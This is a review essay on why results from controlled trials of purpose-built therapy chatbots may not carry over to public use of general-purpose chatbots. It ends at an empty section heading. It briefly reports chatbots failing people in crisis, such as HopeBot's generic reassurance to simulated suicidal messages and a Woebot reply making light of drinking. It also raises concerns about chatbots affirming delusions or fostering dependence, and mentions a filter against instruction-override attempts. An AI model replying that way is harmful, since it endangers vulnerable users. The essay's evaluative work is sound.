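# Why safety results from controlled chatbot trials may not carry over to general-purpose deployment

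## What chatbot trials test and what the public uses

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Early chatbots, such as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA of 1966, followed fixed rules. Today's run on large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and compose a new reply each time, so their developers cannot foresee every reply. Many people talk to these chatbots about their mental health. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports survey estimates ranging from 24% to 48.7% of users.

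Those percentages have different denominators because some come from general-population surveys in Germany and the United Kingdom and others from samples of Americans who already used chatbots, as Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) note in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. In their study, 245 of 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German university hospital (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 who answered a question about crises, 121 had used one during a personal crisis, and 82 of them had found it unhelpful.

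Randomised trials of chatbots as treatments have mostly tested products designed for therapy, which volunteers used for a few weeks. The public uses general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are open to almost anyone, for any purpose and any length of time. Lawsuits and case reports link these general-purpose chatbots to suicides and delusions. How far a good result for a therapy chatbot applies to a general-purpose one depends on what a trial can establish.

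### What chance assignment establishes

Suppose a depressed person uses a chatbot for some months and feels better. The chatbot may have had nothing to do with it, since about a third of untreated depressions lift within six months, as Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, point out. The effect of a treatment on one person is the difference between two outcomes:

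τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Here Yᵢ(1) is person i's state after the treatment and Yᵢ(0) is the state the same person would have reached without it, so nobody can observe both.

A randomised controlled trial, or trial for short, avoids the problem by comparing groups. Researchers randomly assign participants to receive the treatment or join a comparison group, which might get usual care or a place on a waiting list, so severity and motivation don't influence who gets the treatment. With enough participants, the comparison group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment, and the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the treatment's average effect. The treated group's improvement since the first day can't replace this comparison, because it includes recoveries that would have happened anyway. Dropouts can also distort the comparison. If the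 people whom the treatment made worse stop answering questionnaires, the treatment will look better than it is.

Randomized trials assign treatments by chance, but they usually don't select participants that way. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) notes that randomly sampling participants from a wider population is often impractical. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), Deaton and Cartwright conclude that a trial's estimate applies only to the people in the trial, who are often whoever was conveniently available. They add that applying it to anyone else requires further argument, even for others in the population the participants came from.

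The people in a trial are the study population, and the users about whom someone wants to draw a conclusion are the target population. A chatbot's average effect can differ between the two because effects differ between people. A characteristic that changes the size or direction of an effect is an effect modifier, and for chatbots loneliness or a history of psychosis might be one. In an invented example, a chatbot lowers a depression score by 3 points in most people and raises it by 1 point in very lonely people. If a tenth of the study population is very lonely, a perfectly run trial will find an average improvement of 2.6 points. If the target population is the public's users and half of them are very lonely, the average improvement in that population is 1 point.

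Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, which is what a treatment does under the controlled conditions of a trial, from effectiveness, which is what it does in routine use. *Tempering implementation optimism* (2025), a paper on how treatments reach practice, credits the formal distinction to Flay and summarizes it as "can it work?" versus "does it work in practice?" In 1967, Schwartz and Lellouch separated "explanatory" trials, which test efficacy, from "pragmatic" trials, which test effectiveness, though *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* (2026) observes that real trials are never purely one or the other.

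Harrer and colleagues describe a common mistake. The inventors of a new therapy find that it works better than a waiting list and conclude that therapists should switch to it, although nobody has compared it with what therapists already do. The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots. Evidence that a therapy app works better than a waiting list is not evidence that it works better than ChatGPT, which many people on the waiting list could already use.

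### Purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots

Developers design, instruct and restrict a purpose-built chatbot for a single use, such as therapy, while a company offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public for any use. Both kinds may contain the same language model, so they differ largely in what developers add around it. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) catalogued these additions in 21 purpose-built systems.

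System instructions are text that the developer gives the model alongside the user's messages. The system instructions for HopeBot, a depression screener that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, fixed the order and scoring of a standard questionnaire and discouraged the model from leaving the script. But instructions alone are a weak safeguard. When testers sent HopeBot simulated suicidal messages, it replied with generic reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care.

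Filters are separate programs that check what the user has written or what the model is about to send. When one assistant detected talk of self-harm, it bypassed ChatGPT and sent prewritten replies with crisis numbers. The generative version of the therapy app Woebot screened each incoming message, looked for an answer in a library of its own material and passed the result to a language model. It then screened the model's output for hate, sexual violence and self-harm before users saw it.

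Memory is whatever the system carries over from earlier exchanges. The developers of ComPeer, another of the 21, added a memory module to keep replies relevant and reduce invented content. But memory can also cause problems over months of private use. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that developers should recognise when persistent memory and personalisation do more harm than good.

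Human oversight means that a person reads conversations and can step in. Clinicians supervised every reply from the therapy chatbot Therabot and intervened thirteen times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. The pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026) used lighter oversight, with a clinician reviewing every automatic alert; 8% of participants set one off. Most of the studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues collected reported no human monitoring during use, so a purpose-built chatbot does not necessarily have human oversight.

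General-purpose chatbots also have instructions and filters, but these must cover every kind of conversation, and no clinician monitors the conversations as they happen. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

The model, instructions, filters, memory and oversight together make up the treatment version, the exact treatment that participants receive. Small details of a version can change the result. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), the standard text on generalizing from experiments, describes the case of Endostatin, a cancer drug that shrank tumours in Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston. Other respected researchers could not repeat the result, even with drugs shipped by Folkman's team. They succeeded after travelling to Boston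 to learn how to store and handle the drug and at what depth and angle to inject it. Similarly, a trial in which clinicians correct a chatbot's replies tests the chatbot and the clinicians together.

### Three measurements that go by the name of safety

A claim that a chatbot "was safe" can be based on a count of adverse events, an average change in symptoms or a rating of its replies. A chatbot can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

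An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a trial of a therapy app, participants reported injuries and infections along with anxiety and family conflict. These events can happen to anyone, so the comparison between groups is more informative than either group's rate alone. Of the 322 people with the app, 36.96% reported an event, compared with 38.28% of the 209 without it. No event met the standard for a serious adverse event.

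That is more careful than usual. None of the 21 studies in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review defined an adverse event, and only two formally monitored them. This pattern predates language models. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (2026), a review of digital self-help for young people, found that 12 of 37 studies described how they had assessed adverse events. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025) found no serious event that any study attributed to a chatbot, but this is weak evidence of safety because it also found that reporting was inconsistent and often absent.

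An average change in symptoms does not show how many people got worse. In the invented example of the lonely users, the trial finds an average improvement of 2.6 points although one participant in ten got worse. Deaton and Cartwright explain that a trial identifies the mean of the individual effects but, without further assumptions, not their median or spread. Some researchers count a clear worsening in a person's score as an adverse event, which recovers part of the lost information if they also count worsenings in the comparison group.

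Ratings of a chatbot's replies measure the text, not what happens to the user. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Raters judge whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, keeps the conversation supportive and respects the limits of an AI. The worst rating on each count is "high potential for harm", but a bad reply may do no harm because the user may ignore it. Morrin and colleagues worry more about the opposite error, in which a person deteriorates through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people while the chatbot never produces an overtly unsafe sentence. Two people in very different states of mind can also write much the same thing.

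### People, treatment, setting and outcomes

Shadish and colleagues call most experiments "highly localized and particularistic". They describe every experiment by four elements, which they adapt from the psychologist Lee Cronbach: the persons, the treatment, the measured outcomes and the setting. External validity, as they use the term, concerns whether a causal relationship holds when these vary. The new case need not be broader than the original. In their example, a preschool programme raised the reading scores of poor Black children in Memphis in the 1980s, and a reader wonders whether a similar programme would raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas tomorrow.

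Chatbots in trials can differ from those in public use on all four at once. Setting here includes dose, meaning how much, how often and for how long a person uses the chatbot.

| | Trial of a purpose-built chatbot | Public use of a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People | Volunteers who meet entry criteria, which often rule out those at high risk | Anyone with access, including people in crisis |
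| Treatment | One product with a narrow task, added safeguards and sometimes staff who read along | A broad product that its company keeps updating, with each user's own history in memory |
| Setting and dose | A study with consent forms and research staff, usually over some weeks | Private use at any hour, with no set limit or end |
| Outcomes | Symptom scores on fixed dates and whatever events participants report | Everything that happens to the user, most of which nobody records |

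A difference in the table matters only if it changes the effect. Shadish and colleagues argue that new circumstances usually force researchers to qualify a causal claim, and seldom to reverse it. But they are describing general trends, and a chatbot can still help people on average after a change in circumstances that is disastrous for a few of them. AI products also change so quickly that researchers have less time to work out these qualifications. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which applies the same scheme to AI, treats a single trial as informative about one configuration. It recommends that researchers name the population, the AI system, the comparison and the study period when they state their results, and say which broader conclusions would need more evidence.

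### The mismatch in the evidence

In their scoping review, Diel and colleagues argue that existing reviews of chatbots and mental health cover structured use, under research conditions, of mental health chatbots with guardrails or clinical oversight, or of tools that assist practitioners. Much of the harm that clinicians and researchers have observed comes from unstructured use of general-purpose models, which people start on their own and no clinician supervises. Diel and colleagues call this a "structural mismatch" and conclude that the existing reviews cannot support a proper weighing of risks against benefits.

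The review screened 3,137 records and kept 119 papers on harm. These fall into five groups: 32 conceptual papers, 29 on chatbots as mental health support, 15 on overreliance in thinking and study, 36 on emotional dependence and 7 on "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during chatbot use. Much of this evidence cannot establish causes. Of the 29 papers on mental health support, 18 rated replies to written scenarios, and 6 of the 7 on psychosis were conceptual. The review includes preprints, deliberately leaves out benefits and does not grade the quality of the studies. It reports finding no randomised trials focused on harm, although it describes one trial with 981 participants. In that trial, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, and people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse.

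The argument is strong on differences in products and people, but weaker on oversight, because few of the purpose-built systems had any during use. It also concerns where reports of harm come from, which doesn't show where harm is most frequent. General-purpose chatbots have far more users than any therapy app in a trial, so they would lead to more tragedies, and more news about them, even if the risk per user were the same. The harms reported for general-purpose chatbots also can't be subtracted from the benefits found in trials, because the two bodies of evidence describe different people using different products.

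## Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots

Five randomised trials that appeared in 2025 and 2026 tested purpose-built chatbots that use language models. Four of the chatbots offer help with mental health. The fifth, Rosie, answers questions about pregnancy and infant care, and belongs here because anxiety and depression were its trial's main outcomes.

Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College built Therabot to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to recognise and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They gave 106 adults access to the chatbot for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list, according to the National Elf Service's summary of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. All 210 had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder.

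*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports Woebot Health's comparison of two versions of its own CBT app. The company gave 81 American adults a version with a language model and 79 a version with scripted replies, for two weeks.

Kai is a chatbot that runs in a popular messaging app and draws on several established forms of therapy. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 weeks of Kai with face-to-face group therapy and with a waiting list among 995 Israeli students.

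Mindsurf is a commercial app that combines a CBT chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) offered it free for up to six months to half of a group of 1,964 Mexican women. The other half got it afterwards.

Rosie's trial was the longest, with researchers following its 400 participants for 12 months. Gallagher (2026) reports on the study, which Norell and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open*, in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*. The participants were pregnant or had a young infant, and came from racial and ethnic minorities. Half got the chatbot, and the other half joined a monthly children's book club.

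The trials share some questionnaires. The PHQ-9 scores depression from 0 to 27 and the GAD-7 scores anxiety from 0 to 21, and higher scores mean worse symptoms. Angelucci and colleagues give their main result in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary between people.

| | Therabot | Woebot | Kai | Mindsurf | Rosie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 US adults with clinical symptoms | 160 US adults | 995 Israeli students | 1,964 Mexican women | 400 US women from minority groups |
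| Entry rules | No active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis | No suicidal plan or intent, no attempt in the past year | University students reporting distress | At least mild distress, limited income and education | Pregnant or with an infant under six months |
| Limits on the chatbot | Training on therapy dialogues, crisis detector | One CBT exercise and a gratitude journal, several filters | Established therapy methods, risk alerts | Mental health topics only, distress detector | Health questions, emergency information |
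| Human oversight | Staff read every reply after it went out | Safety monitoring, full review afterwards | Support team on call day and night | Professionals read a sample of chats | Social worker on call for emergencies (pilot study) |
| Length | 4 weeks, then 4 without reminders | 2 weeks | 12 weeks, then 3 months of follow-up | 6 months | 12 months |
| Comparison | Waiting list | Scripted Woebot | Group therapy and waiting list | Access after 6 months | Children's book club |
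| Main result | Depression fell 3.5 points more | Similar satisfaction and bond with the app | Anxiety 2.2 and depression 2.0 points better than waiting list | Mental health 0.29 standard deviations better | No difference in anxiety or depression |
| Checks for harm | Staff interventions: 15 for safety, 13 to correct replies | Adverse events, review of 2,207 replies | Risk alerts, symptom scores | Rates of severe symptoms | Symptoms, complications and emergency visits, all self-reported |

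The Kai and Mindsurf trials are large for the field. In an earlier meta-analysis that Angelucci and colleagues cite, the median study had 148 participants and lasted four weeks.

### Who got into the trials

The trials recruited many of their participants through advertisements. The Therabot team ran a national campaign on Meta's platforms, according to a summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Woebot Health's contractor used social media, patient databases and primary care networks. People who respond to such invitations tend to like the idea of the product. About 20% of the Woebot participants were concerned about AI, compared with 52% in a national poll, and four-fifths had already used it. Around 60% of Therabot's participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

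The Therabot team also excluded some people from its trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists as exclusions anyone "currently being treated for" active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe broader exclusions, covering people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. A person with untreated psychosis would be excluded only under the second version. Woebot Health excluded people with a suicidal plan or intent and people who had attempted suicide in the past year, but not people who had suicidal thoughts without a plan.

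Such exclusion rules are sensible for an unproven treatment, but enrolling more eligible volunteers cannot show how the chatbot affects the people excluded. A chatbot that helped depressed people but fed the delusions of people with psychosis would appear only helpful in a trial that excluded the second group.

Screening does not remove all risk. Therabot's staff still had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as when participants expressed suicidal thoughts. Some participants may not have disclosed such thoughts at screening, and others may have got worse during the study.

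Only five of the 21 studies in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review excluded people because of suicidal thoughts, but the review includes prototype tests and feasibility studies as well as trials, and it could not count exclusions that researchers didn't report. Some exclusion rules were broader than those for Therabot and Woebot. The developers of Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot, also excluded people who were in therapy or took psychiatric medication. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in late 2025 that excluded anyone who had a serious mental illness, was receiving psychotherapy, or had had any thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks.

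The Mindsurf and Rosie trials recruited more broadly. For Mindsurf, Angelucci and colleagues required a minimum level of distress but set no maximum and listed no psychiatric exclusions. Across the follow-up surveys, 62% of the women in the comparison group had at least moderate depression. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, the registry entry for the Rosie trial, excludes only non-Hispanic white women and mothers who were under 14 when their child was born. So broad recruitment is possible, at least when the chatbot has a narrow task and someone can follow up on emergencies.

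Even an open trial loses most of the people it might have reached. Angelucci and colleagues recorded the losses at each stage of their recruitment on Facebook and Instagram:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | 825,727 | |
| Clicked on it | 31,259 | 3.8% |
| Completed the screening survey | 6,690 | 21% |
| Met the criteria | 2,923 | 44% |
| Completed the baseline survey two days later | 2,184 | 75% |
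| Signed a pledge to take part | 1,964 | 90% |

One in 420 people who saw the trial's advertisements enrolled. That figure exaggerates how selected the participants were, since most people scroll past most advertisements and many viewers would never have wanted a mental health app. Among those who clicked, one in 16 enrolled. The formal criteria excluded 3,767 people, far fewer than the 24,569 who clicked but did not finish a short survey.

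Whether these losses matter depends on who dropped out. Angelucci and colleagues found that the women at successive stages of recruitment had similar characteristics, apart from those used as selection criteria. This is reassuring about age, children, employment and the other characteristics the surveys covered, but nobody has such data on people who never filled in the first survey. The pledge, which the researchers used to reduce dropout, also favours people who keep commitments and expect to be well enough to answer questions in six months.

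### Restrictions and staff as part of the treatment

The Dartmouth team started from two general language models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, and trained them further on therapy dialogues. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist oversaw the choice of material. A separate program screened messages for signs of crisis. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes an on-screen button that then let users call the emergency number or a crisis line. During the four-week treatment, participants also got a daily reminder to use the chatbot.

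Staff read every reply, but only after Therabot had sent it, so they had to contact the participant to correct a bad one. They did this 13 times. About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. If each correction went to a different person, about one user in eight needed one within a few weeks.

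The staff's 28 interventions, counting both kinds, probably did not produce the average benefit. To account for a 3.5-point advantage across 106 people, each would have had to lower someone's depression score by about 13 points. The interventions may still have affected safety, because a single conversation can determine whether grave harm occurs. The trial had no group that used Therabot unsupervised, so it cannot show how the 15 safety cases would have ended without the staff. Participants may also write differently, or feel better looked after, when they know that someone is reading.

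Woebot Health relied more on software. The trial version offered one CBT exercise, in which users identify and challenge a negative thought, and a gratitude journal. If a message suggested that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else, the app offered a list of helplines instead of passing the message to the language model. Another filter caught off-topic messages, including attempts to override the model's instructions. Before the trial, testers posing as 42 invented users failed to make the system break its rules.

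Little of what participants read came from the language model. Campellone and colleagues counted 2,207 generated replies, about 27 per person, but the average participant had 267 exchanges with the app. Unless many exchanges contained several generated replies, scripted text made up around nine-tenths of the conversation. The trial therefore tested a scripted programme with some generated passages, and its clean safety record is weak evidence that a model composing every sentence would be safe.

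When Kai detects acute distress, it alerts a 24-hour human support team, according to *Therapy at your fingertips*, Reichman University's announcement of the results. The company behind Mindsurf restricts the chatbot to conversations about mental health and periodically tests it with risky messages. Mental health professionals read a sample of anonymised conversations, and a second AI system looks for signs of acute distress so that someone can follow up. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, an earlier pilot study, reports that Rosie drew its answers from a prepared store of knowledge and automatically gave information about emergency services, and that a clinical social worker contacted the participant within 24 hours of a possible emergency.

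For Kai and Mindsurf, this oversight is part of the product, so a customer outside the trial should get something close to what participants got. Having people read every Therabot reply is harder to sustain. Olisaeloka and colleagues call it the most rigorous human oversight in their review but doubt that it could work at scale. They suggest that software flag the riskier conversations for people to read, which is roughly what Mindsurf does.

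Few of the other products in the review had comparable supervision. Among the exceptions, Limbic Care operated within group therapy in Britain's National Health Service, where clinicians monitored the conversations. Counsellors supervised VCounselor in real time, and therapists using ExpandXR, an augmented-reality system for exposure therapy, could end a session at any time. The trials of Therabot, Kai and Mindsurf thus tested products with stronger safeguards than many others labelled "purpose-built". Their results may not hold for a therapy app that has good instructions but no human supervision, let alone for a general-purpose chatbot.

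### How large the benefits were

Therabot had the largest effect. Its users' depression scores fell by an average of 6.13 points in four weeks, while the waiting-list group's fell by 2.63, a difference of 3.5 points. At eight weeks the difference was 3.7. The users' average improvement exceeds the 5 points that doctors regard as clinically meaningful, but the difference between the groups does not. Because that threshold applies to individual patients, an average difference of 3.5 points can still mean that many more of them reach it.

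Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more among Therabot's users than among people on the waiting list, by about 0.8 standard deviations each. These estimates are imprecise. For anxiety, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.4 to 1.3. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, which can bias their answers to questionnaires. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet.

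Shoshani and colleagues made a stronger comparison by including group therapy as well as a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users had improved on the GAD-7 anxiety scale by 2.15 points more than the waiting list and by 2.17 points more than students in group therapy. These figures are almost identical, so group therapy must have done about as much for anxiety as waiting did. The university's announcement presents the second figure as a victory over human-led therapy, but Kai beat a treatment that was not working for that symptom in that trial. On a 100-point scale of well-being, group therapy did do better than waiting, by about 3 points, and Kai did better still, by 9.

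Kai's users also improved on depression by about 2 points more than the waiting list, but post-traumatic symptoms did not differ between the groups. The announcement reports that 58% of users who began with clinical levels of anxiety moved into the healthy range. That figure has no comparison group, a more serious limitation because the trial took place during a long period of security tension in Israel.

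Mindsurf has the strongest evidence of a lasting benefit. An index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being improved by about 0.3 standard deviations after one and two months and by 0.25 after six. Half of the women with access had at least moderate depression over the follow-up period, compared with 62% of those without. For anxiety, the figures were 34% and 43%. Women with access were also about a third more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, so the app did not displace ordinary care. Angelucci and colleagues calculate that the extra therapy explains only a small part of the improvement.

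These are self-reports from women who knew they had the app, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. Angelucci and colleagues tested this by telling a random subset what the study hoped to find, and the measured benefit did not grow. It was also no larger among women whom an earlier questionnaire had identified as keen to make a good impression. The economists and mental health experts whom the researchers asked to predict the results expected less than half the effect the trial found.

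Rosie had no measurable effect on mental health. After 12 months, the groups differed by 0.10 points on the GAD-7, in favour of the book club, and by 0.23 on the PHQ-9, in favour of the chatbot. The upper limit of the confidence interval for depression was a benefit of 1.05 points, well below the effects of Therabot and Kai. But Rosie's users had little room to improve. Their median PHQ-9 score at the start was 3, so a fall of 3.5 points was impossible for at least half of the participants. The comparison was also tougher, because the book club included optional contact with study staff, which Norell and colleagues think may have narrowed the gap. The trial is better evidence on giving health information to people who are mostly well than on providing therapy to people who are unwell.

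Results in the wider literature are similarly uneven. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants and found an average reduction in symptoms of 0.30 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.59. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting, ran from −0.85 to 1.67. A new chatbot in a new group of people could therefore make symptoms substantially worse on average or improve them enormously. Part of this spread comes from combining very different trials. One used ChatGPT to answer questions before knee surgery, and another studied anxiety in an English course. Zhang and colleagues finished their search in March 2025, before the results for Woebot, Kai, Mindsurf and Rosie appeared.

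The trials of Therabot, Kai and Mindsurf are still good evidence that a supervised therapy chatbot can, on average, relieve depression and anxiety in people who have symptoms and volunteer for help. Different research teams tested different products in different countries, and chance is unlikely to explain all three results.

A trial's length is a poor guide to how much its participants used the chatbot. Therabot's users spent an average of 6.2 hours with it. Mindsurf's users spent about four hours over six months, and only 10% of the women with access opened the app in the final week. By the second month, those who still used it spent about seven minutes a day on it. An experiment within the trial extended some women's access from three months to six, which increased use by 39% but brought no additional benefit. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the women had learned useful habits early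 and kept them up without the app. This is encouraging for brief treatment, but it also means that the six-month trial tested very little prolonged, heavy use.

Kai retained its users better. According to the announcement, 61% continued throughout the 12 weeks and used it three days a week on average. The researchers paid Rosie's users 50 cents per question, up to $45, which gave them a separate reason to keep asking.

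### How the researchers looked for harm

The two teams that read the chatbot's replies could catch harms visible in the text. Therabot's staff checked for problems during the study. Campellone and colleagues monitored adverse events during the Woebot trial and afterwards had two people check every generated reply. Campellone's team found no serious adverse events and attributed no adverse events to the app. With 81 users over two weeks, the trial could rule out only fairly common harms.

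None of Woebot's 2,207 replies failed the review, but the criteria were narrow. A reply failed only if it gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. When one participant wrote only that they felt hungover, the app replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers disliked this reply but passed it. A reply that agreed with a user's delusion could also have passed if it was polite and on topic. The reviewers belonged to the study team, and Woebot Health employees wrote the paper.

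Another limit of the comparison with scripted Woebot is that it measures only what the language model adds, which is what the company wanted to know. Both versions used the same detector for dangerous messages and taught the same exercise, so any harm from those parts would have affected both groups and would not appear as a difference between them.

Shoshani and colleagues' main outcomes were average scores for symptoms, well-being and life satisfaction, which can hide the deterioration of a few students.

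To protect privacy, Angelucci and colleagues never saw the women's conversations with the chatbot, so they looked beyond average symptoms and compared how many women in each group had severe ones. Severe depression was 2.7 percentage points less common among women with access to Mindsurf, a reduction of 27%, and severe anxiety was 2.3 points less common. Loneliness also fell, which counts against the worry that a chatbot will isolate its users. Women with access were no more likely than the others to drop out of the surveys, so it is unlikely that the worst-affected users were missing from the results.

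This is better evidence than an average, but it still gives only the net effect. The percentages imply that about 100 of every 1,000 women would be severely depressed without the app and 73 with it. The same results could arise if the app spared 27 women and harmed none, or if it spared 47 and pushed 20 others into severe depression. The trial measured depression with the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. None of the outcome measures covered delusions or dependence on the chatbot.

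The only unfavourable difference between groups came from the trial of Rosie, whose researchers also asked about physical health. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, those with the chatbot reported 40% more pregnancy complications than those in the book club. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 92% more, and the difference did not appear when the researchers analysed all the surveys over time. With so many outcomes, one such result can easily arise by chance. A chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy may also lead women to notice and report problems they would have had anyway. Norell and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for further study.

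Participants who used Rosie more had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher than those who used it less, and they slept half an hour longer. Rosie may not have caused either difference, because participants were not randomly assigned to heavier or lighter use. Anxious mothers may have more questions to ask.

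## Trials of general-purpose models under controlled conditions

Some trials have tested general-purpose models. These trials come closer to what the public uses, but the researchers still decided who talked to the model, about what and for how long. Four of the five trials described here used a general-purpose model. The fifth tested Replika, a companionship app in which users can also talk about any subject.

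In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, randomly assigned each participant to one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

Two trials came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 adults each had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which researchers made Llama 3.1, a model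 that anyone can download and modify, friendlier or more reserved and tested the resulting versions on 3,534 adults.

The two smaller trials lasted three weeks. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta et al., 2026) compared ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, with ChatGPT and with no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games.

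| | ChatGPT by mode and topic | GPT-4o for advice | Llama, friendly or reserved | ChatMind or ChatGPT | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 981 adults | 2,302 UK adults | 2,028 UK adults for a month, 1,506 for one session | 147 English-speaking adults | 183 adults |
| Assigned use | Daily for 4 weeks | One conversation | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for 4 weeks, or once | 9 conversations in 3 weeks | At least 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks |
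| Total time talking | About 2.5 hours on average | 20 minutes | About 2 to 3 hours in the month-long study | At least 1.5 hours with ChatGPT, for those who did every session | At least 3.5 hours |
| Comparison | Other modes and topics | GPT-4o on hobbies | Other versions and topics | No chatbot | Word games |
| Main result | No significant differences between assigned groups | Most followed the advice, with no lasting difference in well-being | Friendlier versions increased attachment but not well-being | Less depression with either chatbot than with none | No significant effect on social health |

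### Average effects and the choice of comparison

The trials of Therabot, Kai and Mindsurf left open whether a therapy product works better than ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues compared ChatGPT directly with a therapy product called ChatMind. ChatMind takes users through solution-focused therapy, a brief method that aims to find a small next step, and it refers anyone who mentions suicide or self-harm to a helpline. The ChatGPT group used the ordinary app, and the researchers asked them to talk to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot.

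After three weeks, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had improved more in both chatbot groups than in the group without a chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. On anxiety, well-being and a second depression questionnaire, neither chatbot group differed significantly from the group without one. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

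This doesn't establish that the two work equally well. Kuta and colleagues planned a pilot study that could reliably detect only very large effects. With 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, the study could easily miss a true difference of a third of a standard deviation. Dropout was also higher in the ChatMind group. The paper is inconsistent about whether people were randomly assigned before or after the first questionnaire. If they were assigned before it, some may have left on learning their group, which would explain the uneven group sizes.

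Of the five trials, this one had safeguards closest to those in public use, because the researchers relied entirely on the ones built into ChatGPT. They reported no adverse events, but they had excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition. Their questionnaires also covered only symptoms and well-being, so they could have missed a problem such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

Luettgau and colleagues had some participants talk to GPT-4o about a problem with health, work or relationships, and others talk to it about hobbies. Getting advice lowered well-being for a short time, but two to three weeks later the groups did not differ. The trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none, because every participant talked to the model.

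Fang and colleagues' trial has the same limitation, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, emphasised that participants were less lonely on average after four weeks, but nobody knows how lonely they would have been without ChatGPT.

Guingrich and Graziano pointed out that some earlier trials lacked a comparison group. In their own trial of 183 people, half used the chatbot Replika and half played word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. This is evidence against a large average effect in either direction, but a trial of this size could have missed a modest one.

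### A filter between the model and the participant

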